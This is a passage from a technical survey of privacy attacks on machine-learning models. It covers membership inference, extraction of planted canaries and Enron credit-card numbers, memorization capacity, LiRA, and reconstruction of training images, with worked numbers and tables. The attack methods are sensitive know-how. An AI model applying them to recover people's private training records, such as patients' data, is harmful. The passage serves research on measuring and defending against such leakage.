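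A simplified case shows where the leak comes from. Suppose the records have no real pattern, and the learner averages n = 1,000 of them and scales the result to length 1. The attacker computes a membership score much as Homer and colleagues did for DNA pools, by multiplying the model and the record entry by entry and adding the products. A training record scores about 1/√n, or 0.032, because it is part of the average. A fresh record scores zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a record. If d is 100,000, the standard deviation is 0.0032, so members and non-members are ten standard deviations apart. A threshold at seven standard deviations gives a false-positive rate of about one in a trillion and still catches nearly all members.

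A learner that averages its data is easy to attack, and Attias and colleagues show that no accurate learner can always hide its records better. In their hard distributions, the records share a direction so faint that the learner can find it only by relying on the particular records it received. Any model that points in the right direction therefore also points slightly towards many of its training records.

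#### Categories that can be decoded

Levi and Dagan divide the possible records into n²/δ categories to avoid testing every record. Within a category, the attacker splits a record's d entries at random into d^(1/4) blocks and requires all the entries in a block to have the same sign. A few other entries have fixed values, which give the distribution the average it needs. With d = 10,000, there are ten blocks of about 1,000 entries each. Choosing a sign for each block gives 2^10 = 1,024 records, or 1,022 after they exclude the two whose blocks all have the same sign. With d = 100 million, there are 100 blocks, and a single category has about 10^30 records.

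The attacker can construct one candidate for each category from the model's parameters instead of testing all the candidates one by one. If the developer trained on a record from the category, that record pushed all the parameters in a block slightly in the same direction. Other training records usually come from other categories, which divide the entries differently, so their effects within this block largely cancel out. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the parameters in the block and takes its sign as the record's sign there. Repeating this for every block gives a complete candidate. The attacker then runs the membership test on that candidate, mainly to discard categories from which the developer used no record.

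The number of tests therefore depends on the number of categories, even though each category is exponentially large. According to the theorem, for every ε-learner there is a distribution of this kind on which the attacker recovers a constant fraction of the training records exactly, in time polynomial in n, d and 1/δ.

In this version, the membership test supplies much less of the information. Its yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, while the block signs give up to 100 bits when d is 100 million. The attacker reads those bits directly from the parameters, so the attack requires white-box access and a distribution built to make the bits readable. Levi and Dagan suggest that natural data have a similar structure, since one could sort all images by short descriptions such as "plumber eating spaghetti". But a description identifies only the category. The attacker would also need to read the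 rest of the image from the model, and they leave open when natural data allow that.

### Limits of the proof

The theorem for large domains requires d, the number of entries in each record, to be at least n^8, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a training set of 1,000 records, that is 10^24 entries per record, whereas a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The attack runs in polynomial time, but the time is proportional to the number of categories times d, which for 1,000 records means more than 10^32 steps.

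A more serious problem is that the theorem covers at most 1/(13,824ε²) records, which Levi and Dagan note is below the standard sample size for accuracy ε. A simple example suggests that no learner can be accurate enough with so few. Suppose every record is either some vector v or its opposite, −v, and the more common one has probability ½ + ε. To come within ε of the best possible loss, the learner must work out which one is more common. With 1,000 records, ε can be at most about 0.00027. The learner would have to tell from 1,000 tosses whether a coin lands heads 50.027% or 49.973% of the time, and even the best guess would be right only about 50.7% of the time. With its present constants, the theorem doesn't seem to cover any learner. The limit comes from the way the proof bounds one error term, so a sharper analysis might remove it. Neither the exhaustive search nor Attias and colleagues'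 membership result depends on this limit.

The attacker also has to choose the distribution to suit the learner, and Levi and Dagan prove that this is unavoidable at the standard sample size. If the attack always used one known distribution, the developer could calculate the best model for it in advance. The developer would release that model whenever the average of the training records was close to the distribution's average, and would train as usual otherwise. This procedure would still be accurate on every distribution, up to a constant factor, but on the known distribution the precomputed model would reveal only that the average of the training records had passed the check.

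The assumption that the attacker knows the parameter θ matters less. Levi and Dagan show that in the attack on large domains, the attacker can use fresh samples from the distribution instead. However, the attacker then needs more samples than there are categories, which means more than n²/δ, while the developer trained on only n.

Someone attacking a deployed model has none of this control, because the developer has already chosen the data. Levi and Dagan describe their results as worst-case, meaning that an accurate learner is vulnerable on some distribution, though a particular model trained on particular data may not be. They also leave non-convex losses open, so their theorem for large domains doesn't apply to neural networks. The exhaustive search does apply to neural networks, but only if the attacker has both the candidate list and a test with a low enough false-positive rate.

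## Controlled experiments on language models: planted secrets and repeated training

Researchers can plant an artificial secret, called a canary, in the training data. If the canary is a random number in a fixed format, they can list every number it could have been and measure a membership test's false-positive rate on the numbers they didn't plant.

### A planted number

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. The model had about 600,000 parameters and predicted text one character at a time. They then scored the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The score, called log-perplexity, is −log₂ of the sentence's probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. These numbers had the lowest scores:

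| Number | Log-perplexity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 281265017 (the canary) | 14.63 |
| 281265117 | 18.56 |
| 281265011 | 19.01 |
| 286265117 | 20.65 |

The canary was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differs from it by one digit, so the score separated the training record from its closest neighbours. The membership tests that Zhao and colleagues studied, by contrast, couldn't separate a customer's record from a copy with one product changed.

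To measure how strongly a model has memorized a canary, Carlini and colleagues sort all the possible numbers from most to least likely and note the canary's rank. Its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A canary ranked first among a billion candidates has an exposure of 29.9 bits. A number that was not in the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so its median exposure is 1 bit.

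Exposure also describes a membership test. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold so that the test just catches the canary. The test's false-positive rate is then the share of other numbers that score at least as well, which is about 2 to the power of minus the exposure:

| Exposure | False-positive rate of the test | Numbers ranked as high as the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 million |
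| 10 | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1 in a million | about 950 |
| 29.9 | less than 1 in a billion | 1 |

At an exposure of 10, the test detects the canary at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but someone trying to recover the number still has a million candidates to choose from, so extraction needs roughly 20 more bits of exposure.

To check this, Carlini and colleagues trained many models to the same accuracy while varying how often the canary appeared and how they ran the training. Extraction always worked when the exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Both figures are slightly above the maximum of about 30 because they are estimates. The researchers fitted a skewed bell curve to the scores of a sample of numbers and extrapolated, which can give a result above the maximum when the canary scores far better than the other numbers.

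### Searching digit by digit

An attacker can find the top-ranked number without scoring all billion. A number's log-perplexity is the sum of each digit's negative log-probability, given the digits before it. None of these terms is below zero, so the total never falls as digits are added. If the first three digits already have a higher total than some complete number, no number that starts with them can rank first, and the attacker can discard a million numbers at once.

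Carlini and colleagues based their search on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The attacker keeps a list of partial numbers, repeatedly takes the cheapest one and extends it by every possible next digit. An invented example with a two-digit secret shows the steps:

1. The attacker asks for the probabilities of the first digit. The digit 0 has a probability of 50%, which costs 1 bit. The digit 2 has 25% and costs 2 bits. The other eight digits cost 5 bits each.
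2. The cheapest entry is 0, so the attacker extends it. The model has no preference about what follows, so every number from 00 to 09 costs 4.3 bits.
3. The cheapest entry is now 2. After a 2, the model gives 8 a probability of 80%, which adds only 0.3 bits, so 28 costs 2.3 bits.
4. The cheapest entry is now 28. It is complete, and everything else on the list already costs more, so the search ends.

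The attacker has found the most likely number with three queries instead of 100. Someone who accepted the most likely digit at each step would have started with 0 and missed it. That method would also have missed the real canary, which starts with 2, because the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0.

On the nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for testing every number. It needs fewer queries as memorization gets stronger, because the correct first digits stand out sooner. If every number were equally likely under the model, the search would take almost as many queries as testing them all. It also depends on the probabilities of partial numbers, which a test that accepts only complete records doesn't give.

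Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. They trained a separate model on the emails of each Enron employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. Within a few hours, the search recovered three of the ten secrets they list, two of them credit card numbers. One social security number it missed had an exposure of 22, which means that only about 240 of a billion possible numbers ranked as high. An attacker who could check those numbers against another source would still have learned a lot.

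### Repetition, overfitting and noise

Canary experiments also show how memorization builds up. When the small model trained on a tenth of the news text, the canary's exposure rose from 3 after one pass over the data to 8 after three. On a smaller sample, exposure peaked when the model did best on new text and stopped rising once the model began to overfit, so overfitting wasn't the cause. An English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorized a canary that appeared four times.

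The amount of other training data makes a large difference. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries, which were sequences of random words, in the training data of Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. The model trained on more than a billion word sequences. A canary planted once had no measurable effect on the model, and one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. That is high enough to detect the canary at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but far too low for the search to find it.

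Differential privacy prevented extraction even at settings where its guarantee gives no useful protection. Without differential privacy, the small model's canary had an exposure of 31, and Carlini and colleagues could extract it. The exposure was 1.8 with ε = 5.26 and still only 2.8 with ε = 1 billion. Once ε exceeds about 21, the guarantee no longer rules out an attacker guessing a nine-digit number with more than 50% probability. Private training caps how far any one example can move the parameters in a single step, and this cap, with a little noise, was enough to stop the attack.

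These experiments can measure detection and extraction on the same scale because the candidate secrets are equally likely in advance and easy to list, whereas candidate passages of ordinary text are neither.

### Thousands of models trained on web text

Hayes and colleagues ran the most thorough membership test on ordinary text. For each experiment, they collected a pool of web pages and trained every model on a random half of it. Their attack, LiRA, used 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given record. Doubling that number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so the attack was probably close to its limit.

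The models were built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The results followed no clear trend with size:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
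| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Bigger models in this table also had more training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million records, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repetition had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data. When Hayes and colleagues trained it for two passes over half the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. The AUC of a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

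An average like this can hide unreliable decisions about individual records. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 records, changing only their order. The AUC stayed around 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions for 18% of the members were split so evenly between the copies that they looked like coin flips. Part of the reason may be that models forget earlier records. In a separate experiment, records used late in training were easier to detect than those used early.

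### Were the most detectable records also extractable?

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 records with the highest membership scores from the 140-million-parameter model after one pass. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from random selection. For each record, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is more sensitive than generating one continuation and comparing it with the original, because it also detects passages that the model would produce only after many attempts.

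The highest probability was about 0.0067, for a member, so an attacker would need about 150 attempts on average to generate that passage. For most records, members and non-members alike, the probability was around 10^−44 or lower. This is an average of less than 14% per token, so the model was predicting the text without reproducing it from memory.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a high membership score was no sign that the attacker could extract a record's text. The experiment measured extraction only for the top 1,000 records, so it doesn't show that extractable passages have low membership scores. If even the best passage had less than a 1% chance of appearing, the sample also contained almost no extractable text, which would make a correlation hard to find. A larger model, or one trained repeatedly on some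 records, would be a better test.

### How much a model can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model can store about its training data. They first trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. Seeing one sequence doesn't help to predict another, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization.

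Morris and colleagues count the memorized bits by treating the model as a compression program. A model that assigns probability P to a sequence can encode it in −log₂ P bits. If it can encode a 704-bit sequence in 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604. Adding up these savings over the training set gives the total.

The total amount memorized grew with the size of the training set and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. When trained on more sequences than that, it memorized less about each one. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space didn't go into memorization. Since training doesn't necessarily find the best possible parameters, the true capacity could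 be somewhat higher.

Applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for one of Meta's Llama 3 models, this gives

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, and 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

The model could therefore store at most about 0.1 bits about a typical 50-token passage. Reproducing such a passage takes about 166 bits if each token would otherwise be 10% likely, so the model can't have memorized most of its training data word for word.

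By the same arithmetic, 28.8 billion bits could still hold about 170 million passages at 166 bits each. That is less than 0.06% of the training data, but it would be a great deal of leaked text. The real number must be smaller, because the parameters also have to store grammar and general knowledge. A random nine-digit number takes only 30 bits, the capacity of about eight parameters, so a low average does not protect a particular secret.

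### A scaling law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues next trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates, again in sequences of 64 tokens. They tested membership with a plain loss threshold and reported the result as an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members, and recall is the true-positive rate. F1 is

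F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The hypothetical test from the first section flagged 600 of 1,000 members and 300 of 1,000 non-members. Its precision is 67%, recall 60% and F1 0.63. On a balanced sample, flipping a coin gives an F1 of 0.5, which Morris and colleagues take as chance level.

For a given model, F1 starts near 1 on tiny training sets and falls towards 0.5 as the data grow. Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to this decline. If r is the number of training sequences per thousand parameters, the curve is

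F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 / (1 + e^(0.034 × (r − 33.14)))].

Their printed formula has model capacity divided by dataset size in place of r, but the constants reproduce their predictions only with the ratio used here. They tested the curve by training two larger models on datasets chosen to give particular scores:

| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
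|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the curve but as much as nine points too high in the middle, where it is steepest. At seven tokens per parameter, the test was already close to useless. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,875 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives almost exactly 0.5. That is a large extrapolation, but the trend suggests that a plain loss test is unlikely to work on a typical record in such a model.

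### Extraction rates in the same models

Morris and colleagues also measured extraction in these models. They prompted the model with the beginning of a training sequence, generated the most likely token at each step, and counted a success if the rest matched exactly. When the training set was very small, prompting with the first 32 tokens recovered every sequence. The success rate fell as the training set grew.

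Morris and colleagues found that the F1 score for membership was higher than the extraction rate in every model they tested, and they conclude that membership inference is generally easier. Comparing the two numbers directly is misleading, however, because a coin flip has an F1 of 0.5, while guessing 32 tokens at random almost never succeeds. A membership test no better than chance would therefore score higher than an extraction attack that recovered 40% of the data. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from models in which membership inference reached an F1 of 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero.

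On large training sets, the extraction rate levelled off just above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 sequences that the models had never seen. Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having memorized it, and on average this accounted for all the remaining successes. Without the unseen sequences for comparison, Morris and colleagues would have mistaken those successes for leaks. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends the same kind of check for extraction experiments generally.

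Equal averages don't rule out memorization of particular records. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on mostly English text, with all duplicates removed and more data than the model could memorize. Given a single token, the model still reproduced an entire Japanese sequence, one of those it had memorized most strongly. Of the 20 most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Records with rare words take up a disproportionate share of the model's memory.

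### One document added to a real training run

The models in these experiments were either small or trained on much less data than commercial ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens. The institute then trained it on another 50 billion tokens in a final stage before teaching it to follow instructions. Banaei and colleagues repeated this stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents.

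They chose these documents by sorting candidates into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty, and flipping a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The institute's model was a nearly perfect reference, since it had been trained on the same data apart from the replacements. The main results cover 4,832 pairs for which a search of the original training data found no substantial overlap. The inserted document in each of these pairs appeared once.

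Training on a document once raised the natural logarithm of each token's probability by 0.022 on average, compared with leaving the document out. Over a 50-token passage, that increase makes the exact text about three times as likely. It would raise a probability of 10^−50 to 3 × 10^−50, which is still far too low for an attacker to extract the passage.

A membership attacker can add up the same small increase over a long document. Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.767 using the institute's model as the reference, but their test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting the score for how variable each token's probability is, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document, raised this to 31.4%. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

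An attacker wouldn't have such a close reference model, but using one trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the AUC's advantage over chance. The careful matching was also necessary. Training on similar papers raised the likelihood of scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, and this increase was almost twice the effect of inserting a particular paper. An attacker who compared the two models without matched documents could easily mistake the effect of similar papers for evidence of membership.

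Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and here too the effect grew with repetition, almost in proportion to the number of copies. The test began to detect most of the inserted papers at somewhere between four and eight copies, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The effect also faded as training continued. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 training steps had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

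### Comparing the experiments

The scaling law describes how a weak test fails on typical short records, where a stronger test can still detect some evidence of membership. Morris and colleagues fitted the law to a plain loss test on 64-token sequences. It predicts that membership inference will perform at chance at 20 tokens per parameter, but Hayes and colleagues reached AUCs of up to 0.699 at that ratio, and Banaei and colleagues reached 0.767 at OLMo's 4,000 tokens per parameter. These results seem to conflict with the law, but both larger studies used reference models and longer texts. When Banaei and colleagues removed the reference model, their attacks also fell close to chance.

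The results of Hayes and colleagues don't carry over directly to large commercial models either. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model can store up to 0.18 bits about each training token, roughly 90 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. A typical page that a model like the one in the example trained on once should be much harder to detect, unless the page came near the end of training or the attacker can combine evidence from several documents. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection.

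The canary results are also consistent with the capacity limit. If Carlini and colleagues' small model could store 3.6 bits per parameter, like the newer ones, it had room for about 2 million bits, and the number took up only 30. A model with limited capacity can't retain most of its training data, but it can easily retain a random number repeated in a small dataset. For the same reason, a few records could still leak in full from the large training sets on which Morris and colleagues found near-chance averages. *Leak It* (2026) likewise reports that an aggregate AUC can hide a small number of training texts that an attacker can extract verbatim.

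All three original designs found records that were easy to detect but impractical to extract. They give less evidence about whether some records can be extracted but are hard to detect. A canary that the search can extract must rank ahead of every other candidate, so comparing it with those candidates also detects it. Ordinary text has no such list of candidates. Hayes and colleagues measured extraction only among records with high membership scores, and Morris and colleagues compared average rates across models, so neither study shows whether an ordinary membership test would flag each passage that an attacker can extract.

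## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers are where we should most expect membership inference to be easier than inversion. A classifier outputs only a list of probabilities, such as 97% cat and 2% dog. A membership attacker can use these numbers directly, while someone who wants the training images has to work backwards from them or from the model's parameters. With a language model, an attacker can prompt for a training passage and read the answer, because the output is text.

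### Classical inversion finds a typical member of a class

The attack on facial-recognition models from the first section is an example of classical inversion. Instead of adjusting the model's parameters, as in training, the attacker keeps them fixed, starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to lower the loss for a chosen class. The result is an image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.

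A classifier can be highly confident about an image that looks like random noise. Wen and colleagues, who compared ten attacks in *SoK*, used this method to make such images with a confidence above 90%. Later attacks therefore push the search towards realistic images. DeepDream penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Many networks store statistics about their training images in their parameters, and DeepInversion also looks for images that match these statistics. The most realistic results come from attacks that use an image generator, a separate network that the attacker trains on similar pictures to turn a list of random numbers into an image. The attacker adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images that look like faces, for example.

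None of these methods is designed to recover a particular training image. If a class contains 20 photographs of one person, the model's confidence depends on what the photographs have in common. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) tested classical inversion on models trained for the study. When the training set was 20 points on a circle, inversion recovered seven of them. On photographs and handwritten digits, it produced noise or blurry class representatives.

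In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, none of the ten attacks reconstructed the training data exactly. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs of celebrities and matched each attack's outputs to the nearest training images of the same class. For PLGMI, one of the strongest generator-based attacks, the share of training images with at least one match fell from 100% on the smallest set to 19% on the largest. These figures overstate the attacks' success, because the nearest image counts as a match however different it is. For example, the original face attack also scored 100% on the smallest set, with an average similarity of 0.014 on a scale where identical images score 1.

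The same researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare reconstructions from models trained on six different amounts of data and pick the one that looked most like the original for each of 1,000 photographs. For PLGMI, GPT-4o picked the reconstruction from the smallest training set 325 times and the one from the largest 68 times. If size made no difference, it would have picked each about 167 times. Models memorize individual images more strongly when they have fewer of them, which could explain the result. But an attack that recovers only typical members of a class would also do better on small training sets, because the typical member of a class with one image is that image.

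Inversion can still reveal something about the training data. When Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some training photographs, two of the attacks reproduced it clearly. But many photographs had the square, so recovering it didn't identify any one of them.

### How LiRA detects a training image

A membership attacker already has the image and only needs to know whether the model's confidence in it is unusually high. Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to measure this separately for each record:

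1. The attacker trains reference models on random subsets of similar data, arranged so that half of the models have trained on the record.
2. The attacker takes each reference model's confidence p in the record's correct class and converts it to ln(p / (1 − p)). A confidence of 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 4.6. The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw ones don't.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that didn't.
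4. The attacker queries the target model once, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio is above a threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member.

Suppose the target model has 99% confidence in an unusual photograph of a cat, which is a log-odds of 4.6. Reference models average 5 if they trained on the photograph and 2 if they didn't, each with a standard deviation of 1. The observed value is about 27 times as likely if the target trained on the photograph. For an ordinary photograph with averages of 4.8 and 4.5, the same 99% is about equally likely either way, so it provides no evidence of membership or non-membership.

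A plain loss test would treat the two photographs alike. Carlini and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but only 48% of the images in the lowest 1% by loss were members. The test was reliable only when it identified images with the highest losses as non-members.

With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The loss test detected almost none. An attacker can instead train all the reference models in advance, without the record, and test only whether the target's confidence is higher than the reference models would predict. This version needs less computation and detected at most a fifth fewer members at the same false-positive rate.

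### LiRA under more realistic conditions

These results depend partly on how the target models were trained. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on models whose developers took ordinary steps against overfitting, such as varying the images during training and randomly switching off parts of the network. They also tested models that had first trained on a large public image collection and then briefly on CIFAR-10. The false-positive rate in this table is 0.1%:

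| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | LiRA's AUC | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.6% | 71 | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| With more regularization | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.66 | 2.7% |
| With regularization and pretraining | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.57 | 0.5% |

The original models were only about six percentage points less accurate on new images than on their training images, but their loss on new images was 71 times as high. They were far more confident about the training images, and LiRA measures this difference. Removing most of it made the models slightly more accurate, so developers would have reason to do it even if privacy didn't concern them.

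Jebreel and colleagues also changed how the attacker sets the threshold. Earlier evaluations chose it using the target model's scores on known members and non-members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, this makes the attack look perfectly precise. Half of CIFAR-10 is 30,000 images, and 0.001% of that is less than one image, so the evaluator sets the threshold above every non-member's score and every flagged record is a member.

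A real attacker has to estimate the threshold from the reference models. On the regularized CIFAR-10 models, this gave an average false-positive rate of 0.033% instead of 0.001%. The standard deviation was 0.466%, so a few badly calibrated cases must account for most of the average. Precision fell to 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and to 67% when one in a hundred was. With pretraining, precision was 71% when one candidate in ten was a member. On the original overfitted models, precision changed little.

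A precision of 67% is still a large gain for an attacker who started with a 1% chance of being right, and Jebreel and colleagues accept that such results could single people out for further investigation. However, it is weak evidence that any one person was a member. At this strict setting, the test also identified only about one member in 400 on the regularized models, even when the evaluator chose the threshold. Repeating the attack with new random choices in training substantially changed which records were flagged, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable.

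### Near-chance averages and exposed patients

An attack can do little better than chance overall and still identify a few members reliably, as in the strict-threshold example in the first section. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found this pattern in models trained on seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin conditions. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They could then calculate a separate AUC for each record, which is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. If LiRA's two bell curves have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, that probability is

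AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the warfarin example. The unusual cat photograph would have an AUC of 0.98 and the ordinary one 0.58. A patient's score is the highest of their records' scores, since detecting one record is enough to show that the patient was in the training data.

In every dataset, the attack's aggregate performance was close to chance, but a small group of patients was highly exposed. Sampling error can't explain the highest scores. With 100 models on each side, the estimated AUC for a record with a true AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so even the maximum over many such records would stay far below 0.95.

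Larger models exposed more people. None of the skin photographs reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network. One in 10,000 did with a larger network of the same kind, and one in ten did with a large vision transformer pretrained on 14 million other images. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so Knolle and colleagues counted each photograph as a separate person.

The last result seems to conflict with Jebreel and colleagues' finding that pretraining offers protection, but their pretrained model was a different type of network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for only five passes with strong regularization. The vision transformer also differed from the smaller networks in size and image resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. A developer can't assume that starting from a pretrained model protects the training data.

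Rare records were the easiest to detect. In the mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were about 13 times as common among the most detectable 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models predicted only breast density. In the emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most detectable records as overall.

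Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, using a third published model as their only reference, and obtained AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images rather than membership.

Training on a patient's records can also change a model's predictions for later records that weren't in the training set. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on later ones. With one type of model for emergency-department data, training on a patient significantly changed the predictions for 94% of the training records and 2% of the same patients' later records. They found some effects on electrocardiograms more than 25 years later. An attacker might therefore detect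 a patient without having the exact record from the training set. This also makes reconstruction harder, because a signal shared by several of a patient's records doesn't show which one the developer used. But the researchers found these effects by comparing two groups of 100 models each, and an attacker with only one target model would miss many of them.

### Recovering one missing image

The attacks on actual training images required far more knowledge than LiRA does. Balle and colleagues tested their informed attacker, who knows every training record but one. They began with simple models for which the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly.

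In ordinary logistic regression, training ends when the prediction errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by each feature. Suppose an attacker knows every patient's record but one. If the errors on the known records add up to −0.2, and those errors multiplied by the patients' ages add up to −8, then the missing patient's error must be 0.2, and that error times the patient's age must be 8, so the patient is 40. The attacker can recover every other feature the same way. The method works whether or not the model is overfitted.

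Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the calculation:

1. The attacker takes a pool of other images and, for each one, trains a model on the known records plus that image.
2. The attacker trains a reconstructor network that takes a model's parameters as input and outputs the image that was added.
3. The attacker feeds the released model's parameters into the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate of the missing image.

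They counted the attack as successful if its average error was lower than the error of the closest image the attacker already had. This table shows the mean squared error over 1,000 target images, where MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Reconstruction from the parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
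| Reconstruction from the model's outputs on a few hundred images | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Reconstruction without knowing the initial parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the training set contained 50,000 other images. The target models weren't badly overfitted, although those trained on CIFAR-10 were small and only 40–50% accurate. An ordinary classifier's parameters can therefore hold enough information to reconstruct a particular training image, and an attacker can get much of that information from the classifier's outputs.

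Reconstructing a training image took many more models than detecting one. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed about 10,000 models to produce a reconstruction closer to the target than any image it already had, while LiRA used 256 to test the whole dataset. The attacker also had to know the random parameters from which training started, because different starting values lead to different final parameters even on the same data. Balle and colleagues tried to remove this requirement on MNIST by training 5 million models from varied starting points, but the error didn't improve. LiRA doesn't need the initial parameters, because it uses only the model's confidence in one record, and its reference models can start from any random values.

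Balle and colleagues note that an attacker knows the model's starting weights if the developer fine-tuned a public model or published code with a fixed random seed. Although pretraining made membership inference harder in the experiments by Jebreel and colleagues, it can therefore remove one of the main obstacles to reconstruction.

#### Noise that stopped reconstruction

Balle and colleagues then trained the MNIST models with differential privacy. Even large values of ε stopped the reconstructions, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Under strong privacy, the reconstructor still produced realistic digits, but the wrong ones, so an attacker without the original couldn't tell from the image quality that the attack had failed.

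These values of ε were much too large to guarantee protection against a membership attacker with the same knowledge. The result fits the calculation in the theory section, where a guarantee that allows near-certain detection still rules out guessing a nine-digit number. Balle and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may instead have failed because it copes badly with noise. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a better attack would fail.

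### Recovering many images from the parameters alone

Haim and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the other records. Their attacker has only the parameters of a small network that sorts images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. The attack relies on a theorem about what happens when certain networks train for a very long time. The parameters θ, up to their overall scale, approach a point where

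θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ.

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training image i, and gᵢ describes how the model's output for that image changes with each parameter. The weight λᵢ is positive or zero, and it can be positive only for images on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes.

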